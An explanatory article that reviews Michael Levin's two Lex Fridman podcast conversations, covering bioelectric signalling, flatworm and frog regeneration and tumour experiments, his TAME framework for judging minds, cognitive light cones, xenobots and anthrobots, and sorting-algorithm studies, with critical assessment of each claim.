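# Michael Levin's conversations with Lex Fridman on cells, minds and AI

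## What are the two conversations, and what is bioelectricity?

Michael Levin is a biologist at Tufts University who studies how cells cooperate to build, maintain and repair a body. He is best known for arguing that electrical signals between ordinary cells, not just nerve cells, help determine what those cells build. Lex Fridman is a computer scientist who hosts a podcast of long interviews, many with scientists and engineers. He learned of Levin's work through Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who co-founded OpenAI.

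Michael Levin and Lex Fridman have recorded two conversations of about three hours each. Episode #325 of the Lex Fridman Podcast came out on 1 October 2022, and #486 on 30 November 2025. There is no sign of a third as of December 2026. Much of the 2022 episode concerns laboratory research, with chapters on embryos, regenerative medicine and cancer, and about 25 minutes on bioelectricity and flatworms. The 2025 episode has no chapter devoted to bioelectricity. Its longest chapter, about 46 minutes, concerns a non-physical space of patterns from which, Levin proposes, minds and bodies get their forms. The change is partly one of emphasis, since the 2022 episode already had a chapter on "unconventional cognition".

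Levin gives a practical reason for discussing these ideas now. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Michael Levin*, which covers the 2025 episode, he says he had held such ideas for more than thirty years: "I never talked about them before because they weren't actionable before." One of his examples is ageing. If cells rely on stored electrical patterns to keep the body in shape, decline might come from patterns that blur, or from cells that respond more and more sluggishly to intact patterns. Doctors would have to reinforce the patterns in the first case and make the cells more sensitive in the second, and Levin says his laboratory is working on both. Whether his ideas are true is a question for experiments, most of which start from voltage.

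### From ion channels to body shape

The inside of nearly every cell is electrically negative relative to its surroundings. Pumps in the cell's membrane push charged atoms, called ions, across it, while protein pores called ion channels let particular ions leak back. The balance of pumping and leaking sets the voltage across the membrane. *The interplay between genetic and bioelectrical signaling permits a spatial regionalisation* defines the resting potential as this voltage when the total current is zero. A cell can change its voltage by opening or closing some of its channels, without changing its DNA.

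Biologists call a cell depolarised when the voltage difference across its membrane is smaller than usual and hyperpolarised when it is larger. Mature cells mostly have voltages between about −40 and −100 millivolts, according to *The electrical tumor microenvironment*, a review from August 2026. Most cancer cells have voltages between 0 and −40, as do stem cells and other dividing cells.

Gap junctions turn these separate voltages into a pattern. A gap junction is a channel that connects the insides of two neighbouring cells. Ions pass directly through it, which brings the two cells' voltages closer together. A patch of tissue with many open junctions settles near one voltage, while neighbouring patches with few open junctions between them can hold different voltages. This pattern of more and less polarised regions changes far more slowly than the spikes of a nerve cell.

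For such a map to affect growth, voltage has to affect which genes are turned on and off. In *Transmembrane voltage potential is an essential cellular parameter*, Chernet and Levin (2013) identified one likely mechanism in frog embryos. A transporter protein called SLC5A8 exchanges sodium and butyrate, a small fatty acid, across the cell membrane, and its activity depends on the membrane's voltage. Butyrate inhibits histone deacetylases, enzymes that influence how tightly a cell packs its DNA and therefore which genes it can use. Under this proposal, a change in voltage alters how much butyrate the cell holds, which in turn alters gene activity. Chernet and Levin say only that butyrate "might be responsible" for this last step.

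### Running rules forward and correcting errors

Levin accepts the chemistry but objects to what he calls the open-loop account of how it produces a body. The standard illustration of that account is a cellular automaton such as the Game of Life, a grid of squares in which each square turns on or off according to its neighbours. Elaborate shapes can appear, but nothing in the grid compares them with a target. If someone erases a corner, the same rules continue from the damaged state, whether or not the original shape returns.

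A thermostat has a goal state, the set temperature, and acts to reduce the difference between it and the current temperature. If someone opens a window, the heating runs for longer. Levin thinks that growing and regenerating tissue works in a similar way, and he often points to the salamander, which regrows a severed limb with the right number of fingers and then stops. He takes his criterion for intelligence from the psychologist William James, who defined it as reaching the same goal by different means.

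He also objects on engineering grounds that a doctor can use an open-loop model to predict what a set of rules will produce, but not to find the rules that would produce a desired limb. Controlling a thermostat, by contrast, requires only knowing how to change its setting.

The contrast is less clear in real tissue than in theory. Every part of a thermostat also follows local physical rules, and the thermostat corrects errors only because of how those parts connect. Finding that cells obey local rules would therefore not refute Levin. Watching a wound heal also doesn't refute a biologist who explains growth by local rules, provided those rules include feedback. An experiment that found the equivalent of the thermostat's setting inside the animal and changed it would be more informative, and Levin says his laboratory has done this.

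### Flatworms with two heads

Planarians are small flatworms that regenerate when cut into pieces, with each piece regrowing what it lacks. A middle piece normally grows a head at the front and a tail at the back. In *Long-Term, Stochastic Editing of Regenerative Anatomy via Targeting Endogenous Bioelectric Gradients*, Durant, Morokuma and colleagues (2017) cut the heads and tails off worms of the species *Dugesia japonica*. They kept the middle pieces for the first three days in octanol, a chemical that blocks gap junctions. Blocking them breaks the tissue's electrical map into more and smaller regions. The pieces then finished regrowing in plain spring water, where octanol washes out of them within about 24 hours.

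After three weeks, a quarter of the worms had a head at each end, 72% looked normal, and the remaining few had no eyes and no clear shape. The drug had affected the normal-looking worms too. When Durant and colleagues cut them again in plain water, without the drug, 23% grew two heads. The team calls such worms "cryptic" because their anatomy doesn't show the change.

| Worm before the cut | Treatment after the cut | Result |
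|---|---|---|
| Untreated | Octanol | 25% two-headed (nearly 600 pieces) |
| Two-headed | Plain water | 100% two-headed (100 worms) |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Plain water | 23% two-headed (155 worms) |
| Normal-looking after octanol | Octanol again | 24.5% two-headed (439 worms) |
| Two-headed | SCH-28080, a drug that hyperpolarises the tissue | 34% back to one head (102 worms) |
| Normal-looking after octanol | SCH-28080 | 1% two-headed (100 worms) |

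The worms that SCH-28080 returned to one head stayed one-headed through at least four more rounds of cutting, while every untreated two-headed worm stayed two-headed. So a few days of altered electrical contact changed what the animals would regrow months later, and a second treatment that acts on voltage could undo the change.

Durant and colleagues looked for where the altered instruction is held in cryptic worms, which look normal. These worms had ordinary head tissue at one end only, ordinary tail markers at the other, and a normal spread of dividing stem cells. But a voltage-sensitive dye showed a difference. In ordinary worms the head end is depolarised relative to the tail, while the cryptic worms that later grew two heads had a second depolarised region at the tail.

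That is the "reading" half of Levin's claim, and it is somewhat less precise than the word suggests. The dye reaches only the outermost few cell layers. The comparison also concentrated on worms that later grew two heads, so it gives less evidence of how the other cryptic worms' tails looked. The team also found that each fragment develops independently, so two pieces of a single worm could end up with different body plans. A depolarised tail therefore indicates that a worm has been altered, but it doesn't determine what any one piece will become.

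### Tumours and limbs in frogs

The tumour work is a second case in which changing voltage alters what tissue does. Chernet and Levin gave embryos of the clawed frog *Xenopus laevis* active copies of cancer-causing genes, including mutant forms of KRAS and p53. The embryos developed growths with many features of tumours. These growths were depolarised, and so were the sites where growths would later appear, so voltage may be an early warning. When the researchers added ion transporters that hyperpolarise cells, the voltage returned to normal and significantly fewer growths formed. Levin told Medical Xpress (2013) that the voltage changes "are not merely a sign of cancer", and the drop in growths supports that claim for this animal.

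In a follow-up study, *Transmembrane voltage potential of somatic cells controls oncogene-mediated tumorigenesis at long-range*, Chernet and Levin (2014) put the cancer gene into one cell of a 16-cell embryo and a hyperpolarising potassium channel into a distant cell. Without the channel, up to half of the embryos grew tumour-like structures. With it, the number fell by 29% for the gene Gli1 and by 35 to 39% for Xrel3, although the cancer-causing protein was still plainly present. For KRAS, they used a chloride-rich bath instead of the channel, and the number fell by 37.5%. These are relative reductions, so if half of a batch would have grown tumours, a 37.5% reduction still leaves about 31% with them.

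A bath also reaches the cells that carry the cancer gene, so on its own it is weaker evidence for an effect at a distance. As a control, the researchers placed extra copies of a natural chloride channel away from the tumour site. These deepened the reduction from 31.5% to 44.3%, while a disabled version of the channel blocked it. The embryos received the channels before any growth had formed, so the experiment tested prevention, not whether voltage can shrink an established tumour. *Cancer: A bioelectric disease?*, an article from May 2026, describes abnormal voltage as partly a consequence of cancer-causing signals and, in certain contexts, a cause of malignant behaviour.

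Of the three experiments, the limb experiment has the least to do with voltage. An adult *Xenopus* frog that loses a hind leg normally grows a spike of cartilage instead of a new leg. In a 2022 paper linked from the Lex Fridman Podcast's page for the first episode, Nirosha Murugan, Levin and others reported enclosing the stump for 24 hours in a small wearable chamber containing five drugs. Over the next 18 months, the frogs grew what Silver, in *Achieving a milestone, scientists regrow frog's lost leg*, calls a "functional, nearly complete limb". Russell, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Limb-localized induction of regeneration reshapes brain and amputation-site transcriptional states*, describe the same result as patterned regrowth with recovery of movement and sensation. An earlier attempt with progesterone alone had produced only limited improvement.

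None of the five drugs is an ion-channel drug, although Levin mentions such drugs in the 2022 conversation. The experiment therefore supports a different part of his case, that a brief signal can start a long, complicated building process that nobody has to manage. Levin told Lansdowne, in *Drug cocktail enables frogs to regenerate amputated limbs*, that the next step was to see in mice how "rapid signals can trigger organ-building subroutines".

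Physics Today's *Bioelectric signaling controls tissue shape and structure* describes an older experiment that links voltage to limbs more directly. Tadpoles regrew severed legs, complete with toes, toenails and nerves sensitive to touch, after researchers altered the voltage at the wound. According to the article, the voltage change "contained no information about those structures", so the researchers started a programme that the cells already had. This supports the idea of high-level prompting, but starting an existing programme is a smaller feat than writing a new one.

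### Is a rewritable state a goal?

Levin uses the flatworms to argue more generally that tissue works toward goals. He told the Lex Fridman Podcast that his group has found where some goal states are encoded, read them out and reset them, and that the tissue then built to the new setting. He reasoned that "if there was no goal, that shouldn't be possible."

Being able to read and reset a system shows that it has memory, meaning a stored state that governs what happens later, but this alone doesn't show that it has a goal. Anyone can read and reset a light switch, and the lamp will follow the new setting for years without pursuing anything. To have a goal, a system must also work its way back after a disturbance. The worms meet this condition, because a two-headed worm that loses both heads grows two more.

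But memory and correction can be explained together without reference to goals. If a ball sits in one of two neighboring hollows, a small push lets it roll back, while a large one sends it over the ridge into the other hollow, where it stays until something pushes it back. A network of cells linked by feedback can behave in the same way, with one stable pattern of voltages and gene activity that leads to one head and another that leads to two. Durant and colleagues themselves call the mechanism a "bistable" switch.

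Several details of the flatworm research suit this reading rather well:

- Quite different disturbances lead to the same place. *Physiological controls of large‐scale patterning in planarian regeneration* lists two-headed worms produced by a drug that opens chloride channels and by drugs that disturb chemical messengers such as serotonin. In *Planarian regeneration in space*, one worm of 15 came back from five weeks on the International Space Station with two heads and grew two again when cut in plain water.
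- SCH-28080, the drug that restored some two-headed worms to one head, can leave ordinary worms with no head at all, according to the same review of planarian regeneration. It seems to push tissue away from making heads, which is not quite the same as writing "one head" into a memory.
- The model that Durant and colleagues propose for the cryptic worms is one of loss. In a normal worm a body-wide signal keeps suppressing the chance of a wrong outcome, and octanol breaks that signal down. Three-quarters of the cut pieces then grow one head and a quarter grow two. This looks more like a damaged instruction than a new one.

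A few observations are harder to explain with a simple two-way switch. *Gap Junctional Blockade Stochastically Induces Different Species-Specific Head Anatomies* reports that another flatworm, *Girardia dorotocephala*, can regrow heads shaped like those of three other species after the same kind of blockade. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, Levin cites deer antlers. A wound to one branch can cause an extra point to grow at that spot in later years, after the injured antler has dropped off, so the animal stores a location within a branching structure. Two hollows would not be enough for that, but a landscape with many might be. The flatworm-head study also includes a computer model of interacting cells that reproduces the changed head shapes without assuming that the cells have aims.

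Levin replies that if one can find, read and rewrite a system's target, the system is a homeostatic mechanism "by any engineering standard", and for him that is all the word "goal" has to mean here. When Fridman suggested that the tissue has a kind of will, Levin declined to use the word, saying "I don't have data for that one." He also holds that understanding something means being able to do new things with it. Someone who knows that a device is a thermostat can control a room's temperature without studying the boiler, and Levin expects similar shortcuts in medicine. The example of the ball in its hollow would not trouble him much, since he puts goal-seeking on a continuum that he thinks may reach down to particles.

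This minimal definition of the word removes much of the disagreement. The network with several stable states describes how the worm reaches its shape, and the goal state describes what someone who wants to change the worm needs to know. The remaining question is whether thinking in terms of goals leads researchers to treatments that a good model of the network would have missed. The flatworm reset does not settle this. Durant and colleagues chose SCH-28080 because of the voltage map, but someone who thought only of a switch would have chosen the same drug from that map. A better test would aim for a shape outside the small family that the worms are known to fall into, or put a new kind of obstacle in the tissue's way and see whether it finds another route.

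### What has reached patients

Levin says the benefits will come in medicine, but the evidence there is thin so far. In November 2025 he described his research programmes as "heading to the clinic, I hope", and spoke of tools that would "hopefully" lead to therapeutics. The papers concern flatworms and frogs. In 2013 Chernet and Levin presented voltage as a new way to detect tumours, and the May 2026 article on cancer still refers to its diagnostic and therapeutic "relevance".

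Research on limb regrowth has moved on to mice, and Russell and colleagues note that the wearable chamber has redirected healing after amputation in them too. Their own study, dated October 2026, went back to frogs to test how the treatment affects the rest of the body. After drugs were applied to the stump for one day, the activity of some genes in the brain differed between treated frogs and untreated amputees. The difference involved 29 genes a day after treatment and 32 genes a week after it. Because the untreated frogs wore no chamber, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the drugs from that of the device, which a trial in people would have to do.

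## How does Levin decide whether something has a mind?

Levin treats the claim that a system has a mind as a prediction about how people can usefully interact with it. He said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "cognitive claims are really protocol claims". Anyone who calls a cell intelligent is proposing to use certain tools on it, such as training or rewards, and others can then test whether they work. This is the basis of TAME, the framework he set out in *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*. He defines cognition there broadly, as the computations between perception and action that let a system draw on its past, anticipate what comes next and generalise from examples. A system can have some cognition in this sense without a brain, and perhaps without being alive, but whether it feels anything is a separate question.

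### The barrier test

Levin begins by guessing which "space" a system acts in, meaning the range of states it can move through. A dog moves through rooms and fields, while an embryo moves through possible anatomies as it develops from an egg into a frog or giraffe. A cell moves through possible patterns of gene activity, a space that Levin says has 20,000 dimensions. He thinks people overlook intelligence in such spaces because they evolved to notice movement in three dimensions.

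Levin illustrates the difficulty with a game of noughts and crosses against an unseen alien. The human tries to make a line of three. The alien knows nothing about lines and picks numbered balls from a box, looking for three that add up to 15. The two can still play each other, because the numbers 1 to 9 can be arranged in the nine squares so that every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15, and no other three numbers do. Someone who tested the alien for a grasp of geometry would find none, although it plays the game well.

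The observer then guesses the system's goal. For Levin, seeing the system repeatedly reach the same state is not enough to establish that goal, because an observer can read almost any goal into a history. Fridman pointed out that bacteria helped lead to human civilisation, so someone could call civilisation their goal. Levin replied that researchers could in principle test this by blocking bacteria from becoming more complex, while still meeting their metabolic needs, and watching whether they found a way round. He called the experiment doable but impractical and very expensive.

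The third step is to put a barrier in the system's way, and the last is to grade its response. If the system can't get past the barrier, it probably isn't very smart. A system that finds a detour ranks higher, and one that uses its abilities in a completely new way ranks higher still. Two magnets with a piece of wood between them stay pressed against it, because going around would mean first moving apart. Some animals do go around. Levin's group has also run this test on simple sorting algorithms.

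The grading matters because a detour alone proves little. A dammed stream also finds another way downhill, but it never has to climb first, and its path can be explained without a goal. A system can pass a useful barrier only by moving away from its goal for a while or by doing something it doesn't normally do. If the experimenter has guessed the wrong space, a capable system will look stupid, and Levin accepts in the TAME paper that estimates of intelligence reveal as much about the observer as about the system.

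People often accuse Levin of anthropomorphism, or seeing human qualities where there are none. He answers that the charge assumes humans have "a certain magic" that nothing else has, and that only experiments can show where a capacity stops. When asked whether the weather is an agent, he says he doesn't know, and asks whether anyone has checked if a hurricane habituates, meaning that it responds less and less to a repeated stimulus. He cites a scientist named Bose, who more than a century ago studied how anaesthetics affect animals, found similar effects in plants, and went on to test metals. If every method in the behaviourist's handbook fails, Levin is happy to conclude that the system has very little intelligence. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* adds that overestimating agency is no worse than underestimating it, because both mistakes make people less effective in dealing with the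 system.

Levin goes too far when he says that anthropomorphism doesn't exist. His own TAME paper warns against attributing "hopes and dreams to thermostats" when this doesn't help to predict or control them, and that is more or less what his critics mean by the word. The real disagreement is that his critics make the charge before anyone has done the experiment, while he thinks they have to wait for the result. Whether it is worse to wrongly assume a mind or to wrongly rule one out depends on the case. A laboratory that makes the first mistake might waste a year trying to train something that cannot learn, while one that makes the second might miss a treatment.

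### Persuadability

Persuadability is how much signals, training or reasons can influence a system without anyone rebuilding its parts. The TAME paper illustrates it with four cases.

| System | How to change what it does | What one needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Alter its parts | How the mechanism works |
| Thermostat | Change the set temperature | How to read and change the setting |
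| Dog | Give signals, rewards and punishments | Which rewards and punishments work |
| People arguing | Give reasons | Which reasons will convince them |

Persuadability and autonomy increase from the clock to the people, and influencing the system takes less effort and less knowledge of its mechanism. Humans trained dogs and horses for thousands of years without any neuroscience. A speaker can leave a lasting memory in a listener without knowing anything about the proteins in the listener's synapses.

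At the upper end, each side may change the other. Levin calls this relationship "mutual vulnerable knowing", a phrase he borrows from Richard Watson. The TAME paper also describes a danger in being open to arguments, since a single bleak or sceptical thought can do a person great harm. The same openness lets people change their own habits of thought with practice.

Fridman asked whether persuadability and intelligence are the same thing, and Levin said only that they are "definitely correlated". But a car is easy to control without being intelligent. A driver can steer it with little effort and no knowledge of the engine, because engineers gave it a good steering wheel. The TAME paper places systems on the scale by comparing the control one gains with the effort and knowledge one puts in, so a car would rank fairly high. The definition in *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* concerns the range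 of techniques that suit a system, from physical rewiring through training to reasoning in language. It fits the car better, because neither training nor reasoning has any effect on a car.

Fridman's main objection was that science needs categories, because it is hard to make concrete statements if everything lies on a spectrum. Levin agreed that categories are useful "when you want to gloss over certain things". His example is the word "adult". Courts need a cut-off and use 18, though nothing special happens on that birthday, and car rental companies, which look at accident statistics, prefer about 25. Neither number explains how an egg turns into a responsible person. He worries that categories such as "living" or "cognitive" stop researchers from trying a tool used in one category on things outside it.

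Levin does not want to call everything intelligent either, because then there would be nothing more to say. In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere (TAME)* (2022), the preprint of his paper, he proposes asking "how much" and "what kind" of intelligence a system has. A system might habituate, for instance, but be unable to learn that one event predicts another. These abilities are also categories, though narrower ones, so his and Fridman's views are closer than they sounded.

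His argument that there is no line is weaker. He says that whenever someone proposes one, a closer look reveals intermediate steps. But gradual causes can have abrupt effects, as when water warms steadily and then boils. Many small steps may lead from a cell to a human brain, and one of them could still have made most of the difference. Levin allows for innovations that scale a system up dramatically, but he finds the process of scaling more interesting than the search for a boundary.

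### The cognitive light cone

Levin thinks systems further along this continuum have larger cognitive light cones. A system's cognitive light cone is the size, in space and time, of the largest goal it can actively pursue. He took the name from physics, where a light cone puts space and time in one diagram. How far a system can sense doesn't count. The James Webb telescope, for example, detects light from enormous distances but has no goals at those distances.

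In the 2025 conversation, Levin gave several examples. A system that tries only to maximise the sugar within 10 or 20 microns, with about 20 minutes of memory and perhaps five minutes of foresight, is probably a bacterium. One that cares about things a few hundred yards away, but could never care what happens two towns over in three weeks, might be a dog. One that worries about the financial markets long after its own death is probably human.

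The fourth example is a being whose concern grows in proportion to the number who suffer. People feel more distress about a disaster that strikes 10,000 people than one that strikes 10, but not a thousand times more, and by 10 million their distress has more or less levelled off. Levin says a being without this limit would be "not a standard human", and suggests a bodhisattva, in Buddhism someone devoted to freeing all beings from suffering. He has written papers on the subject with Buddhist colleagues.

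*Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, published the same year as the first Fridman interview, defines an agent's limits by the events it can "seek to measure, model, and affect". It also distinguishes a physical light cone, the states an agent can reach, from a "care" light cone, the greatest extent of its goals. The definition Levin gave Fridman in 2025 keeps only the care light cone and leaves out sensing.

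All these figures are illustrations. Levin gave the bacterium's numbers as a description from which one could guess the species, and he named no experiment that had measured them. The barrier test suggests a way to measure such figures. Researchers could place disturbances farther away each time, or delay their effects longer, and record where the system stops compensating.

Even with such data, it would be hard to rank systems by size. The definition doesn't settle whether an oak, which maintains its shape within a few metres for centuries, has a larger cone than a hawk, which hunts across miles in an afternoon. The fourth example also shifts the comparison from the scale of goals to the bodhisattva's greater strength of feeling. A person can work to end malaria everywhere, a goal that already spans the planet, without feeling a million times more distress than over one patient.

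### Larger selves and smaller ones

Levin's tentative definition of life is that people call something alive to the extent that its light cone is larger than those of its parts. A rock does only what its parts already do, such as following gradients. Each cell in a salamander has small goals, such as keeping its acidity steady. Although no single cell knows what a finger is, together the cells rebuild a limb.

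Levin told Fridman that he had "spent no time trying to make that stick", and his definition of life does cover some odd cases. A thermostat would count as slightly alive because it has a target temperature, while neither its sensor nor its switch has one. This might not bother Levin, who finds life a less interesting category than mind. When he asked roughly 65 scientists to define life, he found no consensus.

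Levin describes cancer as the same process in reverse. When a cell disconnects electrically from its neighbours, it no longer shares the larger goal of maintaining an organ, and its light cone shrinks to the size of one cell. The rest of the body becomes just its environment. Like an amoeba, the cell then moves to wherever conditions are good and reproduces as much as it can.

If this is right, doctors could treat cancer by reconnecting cells instead of killing them or repairing their DNA. Levin says his group has found that reconnected cells resume their earlier functions. The frog tumour experiments only partly support this, because they tested prevention and not reversal. The comparison with an amoeba is also limited, because tumours prompt the body to grow blood vessels that feed the whole mass. A tumour may therefore have goals that are larger than a single cell's and conflict with the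 body's.

Levin described two ways in which cells could come to share larger goals. One is by leaking stress, by which he means a physical signal of how far a cell is from its goal state. Suppose a cell at the bottom of a tissue belongs at the top, but the cells in between are already in the right place, so they stay there and block it. If the misplaced cell leaks its stress molecules, its neighbours respond as if the stress were their own, because the molecules are the same. They become more changeable and the cell gets past, which lowers stress everywhere without requiring any altruism.

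Levin calls the other memory anonymisation. An ordinary chemical signal reaches a cell from outside, and the cell can ignore it. But if something pokes a cell and its calcium level jumps, the calcium signal passes through gap junctions straight into the neighbouring cell, where nothing marks it as having come from elsewhere. Levin compares this to a mind meld. Cells that share such traces have a joint record of what happened to "us", and can manage a larger area together.

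Levin presented both as mechanisms his group had found, but he explained them through imagined cells and gave no measurements. The second mechanism follows fairly directly from what gap junctions do, although a pulse of calcium is a memory only if it leaves a lasting trace. Leaking stress looks riskier because neighbours that become changeable could lose their own correct positions. The leak would have to be strong enough to open a path, but not so strong that it disorders the tissue.

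### Learning without a brain

Levin argues that learning starts below the level of the cell. He says that networks of interacting genes and other molecules can learn in five or six ways, including the way Pavlov's dogs learned to salivate at a sound that had regularly accompanied food. In these networks, a stimulus is a change in the level of one molecule, and the response is a change in the level of another. Levin says that even randomly assembled networks can learn, so the ability did not have to evolve.

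His colleague Federico Pigozzi then asked what training does to the network. Levin explains integration with a rat that learns to press a lever for food. Cells in its paw touch the lever and cells in its gut receive the food, but only the whole rat connects the two events. Researchers can estimate integration with a number called phi, which reflects how much the whole system does beyond what its parts do separately. Training raised phi in some of the networks but not all.

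Levin thinks learning makes a system more unified, which in turn makes it better at learning. The phi result concerns the first effect. The networks were also computer models, so someone would still have to show the same effect in living cells.

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that a chemical network has a mind, because behaviour alone cannot prove intelligence. The philosopher Ned Block made this argument in 1981 against the Turing test, which judges a machine by its conversation. He imagined a machine with a stored, sensible reply for every possible conversation up to a certain length. It would talk like a person while only looking up its replies.

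Levin answers that a system that knows something and one that "knows" it in quotation marks differ only in how useful the description is. That will satisfy a biologist who wants to control cells, but it doesn't answer Block, whose machine would also be easy to deal with as if it understood. Levin concedes in the TAME paper that his hypotheses about bioelectric networks don't depend on the "minds everywhere" part of the framework.

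Levin gives the example of a caterpillar that learns that a coloured disc means leaves to eat. He says its brain is torn down and rebuilt during metamorphosis, yet the butterfly still has the memory. The butterfly flies instead of crawling and wants nectar instead of leaves, so the memory must have changed to fit its new body. The TAME paper says more cautiously that metamorphosis in moths and beetles "does not wipe all the memories".

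The best-known experiment, from 2008, was simpler. Douglas Blackiston, Elena Silva Casey and Martha Weiss paired a smell with an electric shock, and caterpillars that learned to avoid the smell still avoided it as moths. Caterpillars trained at an earlier stage did not remember as adults, which suggests that the memory depends on parts of the brain that form late in the caterpillar's life. The experiment is good evidence that a memory can survive metamorphosis, but weaker evidence for the translation that interests Levin, because avoiding a smell means much the same thing to a caterpillar and a moth.

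Levin then proposes looking at the change from the memory's point of view. A memory that never changed would be useless to the butterfly and would disappear, so it has to adapt to last. He places patterns like this on a spectrum that starts with passing thoughts, followed by depressive thoughts, which reshape the brain in ways that make them more likely to return. Next come the separate personalities of dissociative disorders, and then a whole human personality. If patterns can be agents, he sees no sharp division between thoughts and thinkers.

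Levin acknowledges that, by his own rules, the idea that a thought can be an agent remains a guess until someone tests whether the thought can learn and has goals. The caterpillar's memories don't pass that test yet, because those that happen to suit the adult body would survive and the rest would fade whether or not any of them was trying to last. To test whether a memory is trying to last, an experimenter would have to block the usual route by which it carries over and see whether it reaches the adult some other way.

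## Where do the unplanned abilities of xenobots and algorithms come from?

Biologists usually explain an animal's shape or habits by saying that they helped its ancestors survive. Levin wanted to study cases where that explanation isn't available. His group makes small living bodies from cells that evolved inside frogs or people, but the bodies have no ancestors of their own kind, and he asks where their abilities come from. He also looks for unplanned abilities in short computer programs, which didn't evolve at all. His explanation, a non-physical space of patterns, is probably the most disputed idea in the two conversations.

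### Bodies without ancestors

The word "xenobot" refers to two different things. Sam Kriegman's computer program designed the first xenobots, in 2020, by simulating many arrangements of frog skin and heart muscle cells and repeatedly keeping and varying the ones that moved best. Douglas Blackiston then built the winning designs from real cells, and the beating heart muscle moved them. The second kind forms on its own. Researchers take skin cells from an early frog embryo without changing their DNA, and the cells gather into a ball. Tiny beating hairs called cilia then move the ball through the water.

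The makers of xenobots disagree about what the word means. *Biological Robots*, by Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, lists their definitions. Levin reserves "xenobot" for a body that frog cells form by default, Kriegman applies it to any "reconfigurable organism", and Blackiston avoids it. The difference matters here because a computer search selected the designed xenobots for their walking, so only the self-forming kind can show an ability that nobody selected.

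*AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes an experiment in which Blackiston and others cut xenobots of this second kind about halfway through with a scalpel. The wounds closed within 15 minutes and none of the xenobots died. These xenobots can also make copies of themselves by sweeping loose cells into piles, which turn into new xenobots. The experimenters have to supply the cells, so this is closer to assembly from spare parts than to ordinary reproduction.

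Xenobots' abilities might have been peculiar to frogs, whose embryos are good at rearranging themselves. Gumuskaya and colleagues tested this in *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells*, using airway cells from adult donors. The cells had spent four to eight decades in the flat lining of a windpipe. Without genetic changes or a scaffold, they formed anthrobots, which also swim with cilia.

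Levin told Lex Fridman that more than 9,000 genes, about half the genome, differ in activity between anthrobots and the original cells. When his group put anthrobots on a sheet of neurons with a scratch through it, the anthrobots settled in the gap and the neurons grew across. He calls this "benevolent", though he adds that it is a single observation. A clump of living cells might help without any motive, by giving neurons a surface to grow along or by releasing substances that encourage growth.

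Levin also claims that anthrobots are younger than the cells they come from. The evidence is an epigenetic clock, which estimates age by comparing chemical marks on a cell's DNA with those of people of known age. Levin first put the difference at roughly 20% and, less than a minute later, at about 28%, which can't both be right for the same comparison. *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots* supports the direction of the change, reporting a "reversal of epigenetic age". Despite the younger reading, anthrobots visibly fall apart between their fourth and eighth weeks, though the intact ones keep moving as often as before.

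Levin hypothesizes that the cells take their unfamiliar surroundings as evidence that they are in an embryo, and partly reset their age to match. Another possibility is that cells with younger-looking marks are better at forming anthrobots.

Most of what these bodies do has a more ordinary explanation. Cilia on a frog embryo move fluid over its skin, and cilia in a windpipe sweep mucus upwards. If the same cells form a free-floating ball, the beating cilia push the ball through the fluid. Embryonic skin also has to stick together and close wounds. Evolution selected these abilities for one setting, and they have different effects in another. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin called such side effects of selection "spandrels" in 1979.

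Levin has heard this reply and thinks it concedes too much. He says evolutionary theory was meant to tie a creature's features closely to its history, and that the tie is loose if selection for being a good frog also produces something completely different. But the theory does explain why the cells have cilia and stick together, and it was never meant to list everything they might do in a dish. Levin has a stronger objection when he asks why anthrobots have four behaviours and not twelve, because knowing that a behaviour is a by-product isn't enough to predict it. The first place to look for an answer would be the arrangement of cilia on each body, and the number must also depend on how researchers group the paths that anthrobots swim.

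### Numbers that sort themselves

In living cells there is always more mechanism to discover, so someone can always say that the cause of a surprise is there but nobody has found it yet. Levin therefore wanted a system with nowhere to hide anything. Zhang, Goldstein and Levin (2024), in *Classical Sorting Algorithms as a Model of Morphogenesis*, used three sorting algorithms, short procedures that put a jumbled row of numbers in order. Normally one program looks at the whole row and moves the numbers about. Here each number ran its own copy of the rules:

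- **Bubble sort:** a number swaps with its left neighbour if it is smaller than that neighbour, or with its right neighbour if it is larger.
- **Insertion sort:** a number waits until everything to its left is in order, then swaps leftwards past larger neighbours.
- **Selection sort:** each number has a target place, at first the far left. It swaps directly with the number in that place if that number is larger. Otherwise its target shifts one place to the right.

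The researchers then "froze" some numbers, so that they didn't move when the rules required it, and added no rule for dealing with this. Levin told Fridman that the row still gets sorted, with the other numbers moving around the frozen one. That was true of bubble sort when one number was frozen but others could still push it, and the average error was zero. When the frozen number couldn't move at all, the finished row of 100 had an average of 1.91 numbers out of order. In bubble sort, a number swaps only with its neighbours, so it can't get past one that never moves.

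Levin was more impressed that order sometimes fell before it rose. He calls this delayed gratification, the ability to move away from a goal to reach it later. Zhang and colleagues measured order as "sortedness", the share of numbers that are larger than the number to their left, with the first number always counted. A row of four numbers can show the effect under the bubble-sort rules.

| Step | Row | Sortedness | Pairs in the wrong order |
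|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 4 1 3 | 75% | 3 |
| 4 and 1 swap | 2 1 4 3 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 and 1 swap | 1 2 4 3 | 75% | 1 |
| 4 and 3 swap | 1 2 3 4 | 100% | 0 |

The rules allow only one first swap, and it lowers sortedness by 25 points. The next two swaps together raise it by 50. The delayed-gratification score is the rise minus the fall, divided by the fall, so this row scores 1.

No number in this row is frozen, so the dip isn't a response to an obstacle. It also depends on the measure. The last column counts every pair of numbers in which the larger comes first, whether or not they are neighbours, and each swap lowers that count. This holds for every swap in bubble sort and insertion sort, with or without frozen numbers, because each swap reverses one wrong pair and leaves the order of all other pairs unchanged. By this measure, the two algorithms never have to move away from sorted order,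 just as the dammed stream finds another way downhill without climbing.

Zhang and colleagues knew that a dip alone proves little, so they checked whether the scores rose with more frozen numbers. Between no frozen numbers and three, the score rose from 0.24 to 0.37 for bubble sort and from 1.1 to 1.19 for insertion sort. Selection sort showed no clear trend. They concluded that bubble and insertion sort backtrack more when they meet defects. But about two-thirds of bubble sort's score with three frozen numbers was there with none, and because the score is divided by the size of the fall, it can also rise when the falls get smaller. Bubble and insertion sort also never move backwards when progress is measured by the number of pairs in the wrong order, so "delayed gratification" is a poor name for what they do.

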